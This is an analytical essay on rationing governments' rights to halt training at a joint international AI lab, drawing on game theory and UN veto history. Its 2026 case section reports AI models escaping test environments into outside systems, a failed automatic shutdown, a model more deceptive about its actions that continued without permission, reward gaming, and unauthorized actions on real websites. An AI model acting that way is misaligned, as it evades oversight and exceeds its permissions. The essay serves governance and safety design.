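In the middle row, each member halts with 70% probability in a group of two, but with only 14% in a group of nine. The extra members don't make up for each one's greater temptation to wait. A lone member would always halt, so a group of nine that fully understands the danger can be less safe than a single government that does.

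The earlier estimate that nine members would stop a dangerous model 99% of the time assumed that any member that noticed the danger would act. Here all nine notice, but the chance of a halt is only 74%. Two or more members act 36% of the time, which wastes halts because one would have been enough.

The dilemma is worst early in the year, when a member gives up the most by using a halt. In December an unused halt is about to expire, so c is zero and somebody always acts. A cap therefore gives each member two reasons to let a danger pass in January. It wants to save its halts for later, and it hopes another member will use one instead.

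Laboratory experiments support only part of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the formula predicts. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, though the formula predicts a rise. In a large group, a few people who volunteer more often than predicted are enough to protect everyone. The 26% figure may therefore be too pessimistic for nine governments, though the students risked only small sums and governments may be more calculating.

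Storable votes can create a similar problem. Casella notes that a chair who reveals which side it is on may lose support, because its allies then save their bonus votes for later decisions where they may disagree with the chair. In a lab, a government that announces it plans to halt a model gives like-minded partners a reason to save their own halts.

The United Nations Security Council offers some evidence from real governments. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive resolution, and a second veto has no further effect. *Security Council Reform* (Wouters and Ruys, 2005) reports that vetoes defeated a little over 200 draft resolutions between 1946 and 2004, and that only 27 of these drew two or more vetoes. In most of the other cases, perhaps only one member objected strongly, but a member that shared the objection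 could also have let another take the blame.

Permanent members of the UN Security Council have sometimes shared the blame for a veto and sometimes avoided it. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) shows that China has cast all 15 of its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia. China has also often abstained when Russia vetoed a draft alone. Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. Vetoes are unlimited, so these governments were not saving them for later. They may have been trying to limit the political damage, which is harder to measure than a halt deducted from a budget.

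#### Taking turns or sharing the cost

Unlike strangers in a laboratory experiment, nine governments could agree on who will act. If they set up a rota, the member on duty knows that nobody else will use a halt, so it has the same reason to act as a lone member would. With c/v at 0.3, the chance that nobody acts falls from 26% to zero, provided the member on duty has a halt left.

The nine members could also share the loss of a halt. If each gave up a ninth of one, each member's loss would fall from 0.3 to about 0.03 of the benefit. Halts come in whole units, but members could approximate this by taking turns over several dangers or by making concessions elsewhere to whoever used a halt.

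Both arrangements require members to agree that a danger is serious. A member that will not have to use its own halt can exaggerate the danger, while the member on duty can play it down to save its halt. A rota should decide only whose halt is used, and all members should keep looking for danger. If the other eight stopped examining models when they were off duty, the chance of missing a danger would rise from about 1% to 60% under the earlier assumptions.

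Asking members in a fixed order would have a similar effect without any promise, because early speakers can leave the halt to later ones. The ninth member knows that no one can act after it, so it uses a halt, and the danger is always challenged. But the ninth member has to use one of its own halts every time until it runs out, and then the eighth has to do the same. Members would therefore want the order to change between checkpoints.

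If members have different numbers of halts left, the one with the most is the natural volunteer because it gives up least by using one. This would discourage saving, because a government that saved its halts would end up using them on behalf of partners that had spent theirs and knew it would step in.

### Threatening a halt without using it

A member can also gain from a halt without using it, by threatening to stop a checkpoint unless its partners give it something. If they agree, it keeps the halt and can make another threat next month.

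The threat is believable only if the member would rather use the halt than keep it, that is, if its stake v is greater than the opportunity cost c. Halting would then leave it better off by v − c, so it would accept any concession worth at least that much. With one halt left in October, a stake of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.63, A would settle for a concession worth only 0.07. Its partners would concede up to the amount they expected to lose from a fourteen-day delay, which could be far more. The size of the actual concession would depend on how well each side bargained.

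Suppose the partners know A's stake and always avert a believable threat to halt by offering the smallest concession A will accept. Each concession then leaves A exactly as well off as halting would have, so the thresholds from the running example still apply. The table compares a year under a cap on halts with a year in which A can halt as often as it likes.

| | Budget of two halts | Unlimited halts |
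|---|---|---|
| Believable threats in a year | 5.5 | 12 |
| Total value of A's concessions | 1.68 | 6.0 |
| Halts that A uses | 0 | 0 |

Under the cap, A gets the same 1.68 that it would have gained by halting, but spread over more checkpoints. A member with a cap of two can therefore make more than two threats. The cap still cuts the value of the concessions by almost three-quarters, because carrying out a threat uses up one of the member's few halts. About 1.0 of the 1.68 comes from November and December. With two halts left in those months, A would rather use them than let them expire, so even a threat over a trivial matter is believable.

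In practice the partners cannot see A's stake, so A can pretend to be more worried than it is. If they go ahead despite a threat to halt and A does nothing, they will take its next threat less seriously. A may therefore have to use a halt occasionally to keep its threats believable.

Such bargains can make the lab safer if A asks for more tests or a smaller release, because the partners may then remove the danger without losing two weeks. If A accepts more computing power instead, the model goes ahead unchanged. A government may be especially willing to trade away a justified halt when the danger would fall mainly on other countries.

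#### Hidden vetoes at the United Nations

In the Security Council, the right to block can have a lot of influence that the voting record does not show. From 1946 to the end of 2025, permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments, by Security Council Report's count. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. The other two were cast in private meetings, whose official records do not name who cast them.

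Vetoes have become more common again. Members cast 36 in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 47 in the ten years from 2015 to 2024. These figures exclude the *hidden veto*, or *pocket veto*, in which sponsors abandon or weaken a draft before any vote because of the threat of a veto.

Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2024) says it is not unusual for the threat of a veto to stop a draft resolution before a vote. Such cases are hard to document because sponsors generally circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect the Council to adopt it. Members can also make a threat privately or implicitly and later deny it. Nobody appears to have a reliable count of the drafts abandoned this way.

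The known cases include some of the Council's gravest decisions. Wouters and Ruys report that France and the United States blocked a strong intervention force during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, and threatened a veto to keep the word "genocide" out of the Council's description of the crisis. In 2004 China and Russia threatened to veto action over mass killings in Sudan's western region of Darfur. Wouters and Ruys thought their motives appeared commercial, because both sold arms to Sudan and China owned about 40% of its main oil field. If they are right, these threats were equivalent to pretextual halts that a count of vetoes would have missed.

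Veto threats can also lead other members to act outside the institution. When China and Russia made clear in 1998 and 1999 that they would veto the use of force over Kosovo, NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation. Governments that faced repeated threats of a halt in a joint lab might likewise move their most important work elsewhere, where the other members could not halt it.

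The record of actual vetoes is also misleading because sponsors sometimes force a vote on a draft they know will fail, to show support for a cause and put each member's position on record. In a General Assembly debate quoted by Security Council Report, Russia complained that vetoes often result from a "tactical struggle" to make an opponent look bad. If vetoes were limited, sponsors could also use such drafts as decoys to use up an opponent's vetoes.

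The Council has never capped vetoes, so its record is not evidence of how a cap would change these tactics. Its permanent members also differ from most lab members in their military power and in the UN Charter's protection of their veto. But the hidden veto suggests that a lab should not judge a member's influence by how many halts it has used.

#### Proposals to restrain the veto

Governments have proposed many limits on the Security Council veto. Most concern the subjects on which members may use it or the publicity they must face when they do.

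| Type of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Subject | No vetoes on action against genocide or other mass atrocities; no vetoes on new UN members; vetoes only on coercive measures such as sanctions or force |
| Conflict of interest | Members must abstain when they are parties to a dispute that the Council is trying to settle peacefully |
| Publicity | A debate in the General Assembly after every veto; a written explanation; a trial vote before the real one |
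| Agreement | Two permanent members must veto a draft to block it; two-thirds of the General Assembly can overrule a veto |
| Time | New permanent members may not use a veto for their first 15 years |

None of the proposals described by Security Council Report, Wouters and Ruys, or Peters in *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto* would cap the number of vetoes a member may cast in a given period. Requiring two vetoes to block a draft would raise the number of members who must object, but two allies could block as many drafts as they liked. The requirement would still have a large effect, since only 27 of the drafts that failed between 1946 and 2004 had drawn more than one veto.

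The limits that have taken effect have had modest results. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but members have rarely done so since 1960. They can avoid the rule by denying that a matter is a "dispute" or that they are a "party" to it. A lab that barred halts made on a pretext could face similar arguments about the meaning of "safety".

The publicity rule has worked as a procedure. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. Members who cast a veto don't have to explain it there, but all of them have chosen to speak. Peters argues that having to defend a veto in public pushes governments to appeal to the general interest, even if hypocritically. Yet vetoes defeated seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, and Security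 Council Report concludes that the debates have not curtailed the veto's use. Wars in Ukraine and Gaza divided the permanent members in those years, so there might have been even more vetoes without the rule. Because only a formal veto triggers a debate, the rule also gives members a reason to rely on private threats instead.

The closest thing to a limit on how often a member uses its veto is a promise the United States made in September 2022. Peters reports that it promised to refrain from using its veto "except in rare, extraordinary situations", but it gave no number and did not define those situations. It then cast five vetoes in 2024 and 2025, and without a number, other governments could not show that it had broken its promise.

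## Setting the number, period and exceptions for halts in a joint AI lab

A treaty that rations halts must set at least how many each member gets and over what period. Almost any change that makes a member less likely to run out of halts also lets it delay its partners for longer. The running example, in which each of nine members gets two fourteen-day halts a year, is a convenient starting point because its numbers are easy to change.

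### How many halts

Suppose real dangers that only one member notices arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and the member uses one halt on each and none on anything else. The number of dangers in a year then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events, which can be used to calculate the chance that the member needs more halts than it has.

| Halts per member per year | Years with too few, at one danger a year on average | Years with too few, at two dangers a year on average | Longest delay by one member | Longest delay by all nine in turn |
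|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 59% | 14 days | 126 days |
| 2 | 8% | 32% | 28 days | 252 days |
| 3 | 2% | 14% | 42 days | The whole year |
| 4 | 0.4% | 5% | 56 days | The whole year |

These shortfalls are optimistic, since the member never wastes a halt on a safe model and never holds one back for later.

The chance of running short also depends on which members notice the dangers. If every member noticed an average of one danger a year that the others missed, the chance that at least one of the nine would need more than its two halts would be 53%. If the whole lab had an average of only one such danger a year, equally likely to fall to any member, the chance would be 0.2%. But if the same member always noticed that danger, perhaps because it had by far the best testers, the chance would rise to 8%. An equal budget is therefore most likely to be too small for the government that is best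 at finding problems.

The last column shows that members can together stop the lab for a long time even if each member's halts are capped. Nine members with two halts each can stop it for 252 days if their halts run one after another, and all of those halts could target a single model. The treaty could allow only one halt per checkpoint, which would limit the total to 168 days. But a member friendly to the developer could then use that halt on a trivial objection to shield the model from halts by other members. A common pool of, for example, six halts would limit the delay to 84 days, but members would rush to use them before others did.

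A better fix is to halve the length of each further halt at the same checkpoint, to seven days, then three and a half, and so on. The yearly maximum would fall only to 210 days, but no group could hold one model for more than 28 days. However, a member whose evidence arrives late would have less time to examine it.

### A year, a number of checkpoints or a training run

A calendar year is simple, but everyone's unused halts expire together in December. Starting each member's year in a different month would spread out the doubtful halts, with no obvious drawback. A calendar year also lets the lab dilute the budget by working faster. If it went from twelve checkpoints a year to twenty-four, a budget of two halts would cover half as large a share of them.

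The treaty could instead grant two halts for every twelve checkpoints. Managers would then have less reason to split a release into several small steps, because doing so would renew members' halts sooner. But they would be tempted to hold fewer formal checkpoints and make each decision bigger.

If each training run has its own budget of halts, a member that uses a halt on one model can still halt the next. But dangers may cluster when capabilities jump, and the member can't use halts from other runs on the flawed one. In the earlier example, there are three four-month runs a year, each with a one-in-six chance of being flawed at all four of its checkpoints. A member with three halts to use at any time in the year cannot stop 37% of the dangerous checkpoints, compared with 75% for a member with one halt per run. The per-run budget looks much better if a single halt is enough for the developers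 to find and fix a flaw, since the member never has to save a halt for a later run.

Another problem with the per-run budget is that leftover halts would expire just as a finished model came up for release, when a delay is worth most to a competitor. Allowing one halt per run plus one for use at any time would reduce both problems.

*Carry-over* lets a member take an unused halt into the next year. Suppose a member may carry over one halt, and all its halts expire at the end of that next year. If its stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third halt in January is worth about 0.73 to it, so a member with one halt left in December would no longer use it on a stake below 0.73. This would prevent most trivial December halts, but not a pretextual one worth 0.9 to the member.

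Carry-over makes members hoard halts more in the autumn. For a member with one halt left, the threshold for using it rises from 0.63 to 0.80 in October and from 0.50 to 0.77 in November. Member A, whose stake in the October cyberattack result is 0.7, would then let the training run continue even if it had no commercial motive to save its halt. Carry-over also needs a limit, because a member that stored two halts a year for five years could stop a single run for 140 days.

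### Testing the caps against 2026

No joint lab was training frontier models in 2026, but developers stopped or restricted their own work often enough to test the budgets above.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was also pausing any work on Astra, an upcoming model, that did not meet stricter security controls. It could not rule out that Astra had "critical"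 hacking abilities.

Two more stops followed in September. After a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September to consult an outside chatbot, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). OpenAI also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and would continue without permission (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

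Anthropic's stops were more spread out. In February it undid three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and then paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In October it suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations after its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites.

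Suppose a government had wanted one halt for each of these events, and that each company's record stands for one joint lab.

| Budget | OpenAI's four stops, July to September | Anthropic's four stops, February to October |
|---|---|---|
| Two halts per calendar year | Covers 2 | Covers 2 |
| One halt per quarter | Covers 1 | Covers 4 |
| Four halts per calendar year | Covers 4 | Covers 4 |

Two halts a year would have been too few in both cases. At the lab with OpenAI's record, the member would have used both by early August and had none left for the escape in September. One halt per quarter works well only when trouble is spread out. Even four a year may be too few, because OpenAI also paused internal use of a model to build new safeguards, which would have been a fifth halt. The blogger thezvi praised that pause in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*.

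If four events fell at random over a year, the chance of all four landing in the same quarter would be 1 in 64. OpenAI's stops probably clustered because capabilities had jumped and because the first breach made everyone look harder. The clustering also spread between companies, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A joint lab should expect several members to want halts in the same few weeks.

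### How far these stops resemble halts

The comparison is loose because all eight stops were the developer's own choice, whereas a halt lets a government overrule the lab. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The closest event to such a halt was the US order in June that led Anthropic to withdraw two models for nineteen days.

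Most of the stops were also partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its holds, and Anthropic's February rollback discarded work without pausing anything for long. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described both companies as slowing or pausing some work, but not stopping. A government with only two halts, each stopping a whole run, would hesitate to use one on a problem that the developers could solve by switching off internet access. The treaty could let a member use part of a halt to impose a narrower restriction, such as barring a model from certain tools.

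The pauses also varied in length. A 14-day halt would have covered OpenAI's two-week pause and the stop after the September escape. OpenAI's largest run resumed more than five weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, so holding it that long would have taken three 14-day halts in a row. Letting a member divide 28 days as it liked would fit this record better than giving it two fixed blocks. But it would also allow many short halts, each of which interrupts the lab's work and takes time to recover from.

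The record is a biased guide to how many halts to allow. It includes only stops that the companies disclosed, and they were running thousands of evaluations with immature safeguards, so a later lab might have fewer accidents. But a company that loses money by stopping is unlikely to stop without good reason, so the events behind these stops were probably serious.

The companies did not always agree on the need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. If two developers who know the technical details can disagree this much, one of nine governments will often be alone in wanting a halt.

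### Refunds when a halt removes its own evidence

If the lab returned every halt that proved justified, only false alarms would use up a member's budget. The member in the running example would still have a 12% chance of losing both its halts this way, however many real dangers it stopped.

Proving that a halt was justified is difficult. If a halt leads the developers to repair a model, the disaster never happens and nobody can show that it would have. A rule that restored a member's used halt only if harm occurred would restore only the halts that failed to prevent it.

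A workable rule would give a member its halt back if the finding behind it held up. When OpenAI paused its Astra model, no attack had occurred, but the incident monitor in OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) classed the case as a "hazard" because the potential for harm was credible. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, and 25 days later, on 1 September, it concluded that Astra had them. A government that had halted the model on 7 August could have used this result to get its halt back, but only eleven days after a fourteen-day halt had ended.

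A member should get a used halt back only if it named the suspected problem in a sealed statement when it called the halt, and the search then confirmed that particular problem. If any fault were enough, a halting member could nearly always claim to have been right, because any thorough search of such a complicated system will turn up faults. During its month-long freeze in April, for example, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the training environments it was using.

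Refunds also weaken the limit on delay. If a member gets back a share r of its halts, a budget of two allows 2/(1 − r) halts on average, which is four if half are refunded and eight if three-quarters are. A careless or friendly judge could therefore restore a nearly unlimited right to halt the lab, while a hostile one would leave the member with a fixed cap of two halts.

### An emergency route and how it can replace the cap

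Some emergencies develop too fast for governments to respond. In the September escape, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within fifteen minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI expects its teams to pause flagged activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In a joint lab, the decision to make such stops must belong to the staff on duty. These stops should never count against any government's veto budget, because a member might then press its own nationals at the lab not to act.

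Governments may still want an uncapped way to halt the lab if a danger appears after they have used up their halts. They could allow short emergency halts that don't count against a member's budget, to give that member time to convince the others. If each one lasted three days and a member could call one at every monthly checkpoint, it could stop the lab for 36 days a year, which is more than the 28 days its ordinary budget allows.

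Deducting halts for a rejected emergency claim deters misuse only if the deduction is larger than for an ordinary halt. Suppose the other members confirm a claim with probability p, and the halt lasts its full fourteen days either way. If a confirmed claim uses up no halts and a rejected one uses up one, an emergency claim uses up 1 − p halts on average. That is less than the one halt an ordinary use requires whenever p is above zero, so every member would call every halt an emergency. If a rejected claim uses up two halts, the average is 2(1 − p), which is below one only when p is above a half. A member would then use the emergency route only if it thought the others were more likely than not to confirm the claim. If it had just one halt left, the second would have to come out of next year's budget.

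Fixed danger criteria would avoid the vote but can go out of date. "Critical" hacking ability might have seemed a safe trigger in early 2026, when no OpenAI model had reached it. Once Astra reached it, most later frontier models could be expected to do so too, and nearly every checkpoint would count as an emergency. Triggers tied to failures, such as a model leaving its test environment or a failed shutdown, would stay useful for longer, but they would miss a dangerous model that had not yet failed in one of these ways.

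### Who holds the halts

Weighting halts by votes would defeat their purpose. Under Forethought's plan, the US would get about 14 of the 18 halts each year, though it needs them least, and each of the other eight founders would get one every two years.

Members can have equal blocking rights even when their votes are unequal. At ITER, the international fusion project, the EU has 45% of the votes and each other member has about 10%. Yet the budget, changes to cost sharing, new members and many other matters require unanimity, according to Forethought's overview. According to the same overview, the International Seabed Authority failed to persuade the US to join without weighted voting. The US might therefore accept equal rights to halt a joint AI lab if it kept its majority on everything else, but this is uncertain.

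**Joint halts.** Two members that share a concern could each use half a halt from their allowances, which would reduce the temptation to wait for the other to act. If enough members join, the halt could count against no one's allowance. Four founders can already block a release indefinitely under Forethought's two-thirds rule, so a natural choice is to let any four halt a training run without using their allowances.

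If each member has a 40% chance of noticing a dangerous model, as assumed earlier, four or more would notice it 52% of the time. Between one and three would notice it in another 47% of cases, and they would need their veto budgets only in those cases. Four or more members would wrongly agree to halt a safe model less than 0.1% of the time. The danger is that a fixed bloc of four members with a shared strategic interest would gain a permanent veto over training as well as releases.

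Joint halts that don't count against members' budgets would also allow longer pauses. Forethought expects that pauses of several months would be very useful while AI capabilities are growing very quickly. A member limited to 28 days of halts a year could not impose a pause that long alone.

**Transfers.** Suppose two allies each see, on average, one danger a year that no other member sees. If each has two halts, there is a 15% chance that at least one ally will run short. If they can share all four, the chance is 5%. But if halts can be transferred, the backers of a risky model could buy up its most likely opponent's halts before the checkpoint. The lab could prevent this by allowing a transfer only when the recipient uses the halt immediately. A government could still pay an ally to halt a rival's model on its behalf, so the lab would have to count a donated halt as the donor's own when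 checking whether halts were pretexts.

**Secret balances.** Partners can take advantage of a member that they know has no halts left. To hide the balance, the treaty would have to hide the starting number, because everybody sees each halt and can subtract it from the total. A sealed lottery each January could give each member one, two or three halts with equal probability. After a member's second halt, its partners would still have to allow for a 50% chance that it had a third.

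Members still get two halts on average, but with an average of one danger a year, the risk of running short rises from 8% to 12%, because drawing one halt instead of two raises a member's risk more than drawing three lowers it. Secrecy would also make it harder for friendly members to work out which of them has halts to spare. It is simpler to make balances public and add an emergency route, which leaves a member less exposed if it runs out.

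### Three designs compared

The three designs below are each applied to the earlier example of member A's autumn. A's stake is 0.7 in the October cyberattack result and 0.9 in delaying the safe December release, which it has foreseen. This time, A alone also finds evidence in November of a grave danger that it has not foreseen, and its stake in that is far above 1. Every member has half of its annual budget left.

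*Plain cap.* Each member has two halts a year, so A has one left.

Under storable votes with a lower requirement for halting, each member has twelve votes a year, and all have six left. A halt needs half as many votes as the other side casts. A's eight partners cast one vote each in October and November and two each in December, when they badly want the release.

*Cap with returnable halts and an emergency route.* Each member has two halts a year. A judge gives a halt back if the member's stated reason for it holds up. Any member can also declare an emergency, which uses up no halts if three other members confirm it and two if they don't.

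| | Moderate danger, October | Grave danger, November | Pretextual halt, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cap | Training continues | A halts it | A has no halt left |
| Storable votes | A halts it | Training continues unless an ally joins A | A cannot win |
| Refunds and emergency route | A halts it | A halts it | A halts the release |

Under the plain cap, in October A again saves its last halt for the December release. The pretextual halt fails only because the grave danger then forces A to use that last halt.

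With storable votes, A would need eight votes to beat its partners' sixteen in December. It has only six, so it has no reason to save them for a halt on a pretext. It can expect an average stake of 0.5 in November, which is less than 0.7, so it spends four votes on the October halt. In November it has two votes left and needs four, so the run goes ahead unless another government believes A's evidence and adds two votes. Storable votes therefore work well against commercially motivated halts, but they work worst when no other government believes A's evidence, which is the case a lone halt right is meant for.

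Under the third design, suppose A expects an 80% chance that the judge will return its October halt. A then expects to lose only a fifth of the halt's value, or about 0.18, by using it, so it acts on the moderate danger. In November it can use the same halt again, or declare an emergency if it expects three partners to agree. If the judge returns the halt both times, A still has it in December. A then uses it to delay the safe release, and loses nothing if the judge doesn't return it, because the halt was about to expire.

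The treaty could close this gap by allowing lone halts only during training runs. Four founders could still block a release under the two-thirds rule, and members would lose their most predictable opportunities to halt on a pretext. A member that alone saw a danger in a finished model could no longer halt the release by itself, though it might have been able to halt the same model during training. With that change, the third design handles all three cases, provided the lab has a judge whom nine governments trust. Without such a judge, refunds become arbitrary and the design is little better than a plain cap that doesn't count joint halts.

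### The case against any cap

The strongest argument against a cap is that a needless halt delays the lab by only two weeks, while a missed danger may be irreversible. Suppose missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as halting a safe model. With twelve checkpoints a year and one halt at each, a cap could prevent at most twelve needless halts a year, so it would be worth having only if it caused the lab to miss fewer than one such danger every 83 years.

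Suppose a lab faces one danger a year that only one member notices. If these dangers are spread evenly among the members, a cap of two halts per member would let one through about every 500 years, which passes the test. If the member with the best testers notices them all, the cap would let one through about every ten years, which fails badly. Both figures leave out dangers that a member lets pass to save its halts, and counting those would make the cap look worse.

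A cap also discourages members from acting early, when it is easiest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. A government with two halts for the year would probably have waited for clearer evidence before using one. Once it had used both, it would have less reason to pay for testing models it could no longer stop.

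How often developers stop themselves is another argument against a limit. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each did so at least four times, although they bore the cost. OpenAI says that its new security standards involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Under a limit of two halts, a worried government could intervene less often than the company building the model found necessary. On this view, the treaty should never leave a member unable to act, and should deal with abuse through measures such as short halts, public reasons and penalties for proven pretexts.

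The argument from irreversible harm is persuasive as long as members stay in the lab. Unlimited fourteen-day halts amount to a permanent veto, and the US, which could build frontier models alone, might refuse to join or might leave after a few halts that it considered pretexts. The other members would then have no power over its training runs. The argument therefore supports the most generous halt right that the US would tolerate, though that limit is unknown.

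Halving the length of each successive halt would keep much of the benefit of having no cap. Each member could halt as often as it liked, but its first halt in a year would last fourteen days, its second seven, its third three and a half, and so on. The total could never reach 28 days, the limit under a budget of two halts. A fifth halt would last only 21 hours, too short to repair a model but perhaps long enough to show three other governments the evidence and ask them to join a free halt. A member that wanted to obstruct the lab could still briefly interrupt every checkpoint. Since every halt shortens the next, members would also still have some reason to save the long ones.
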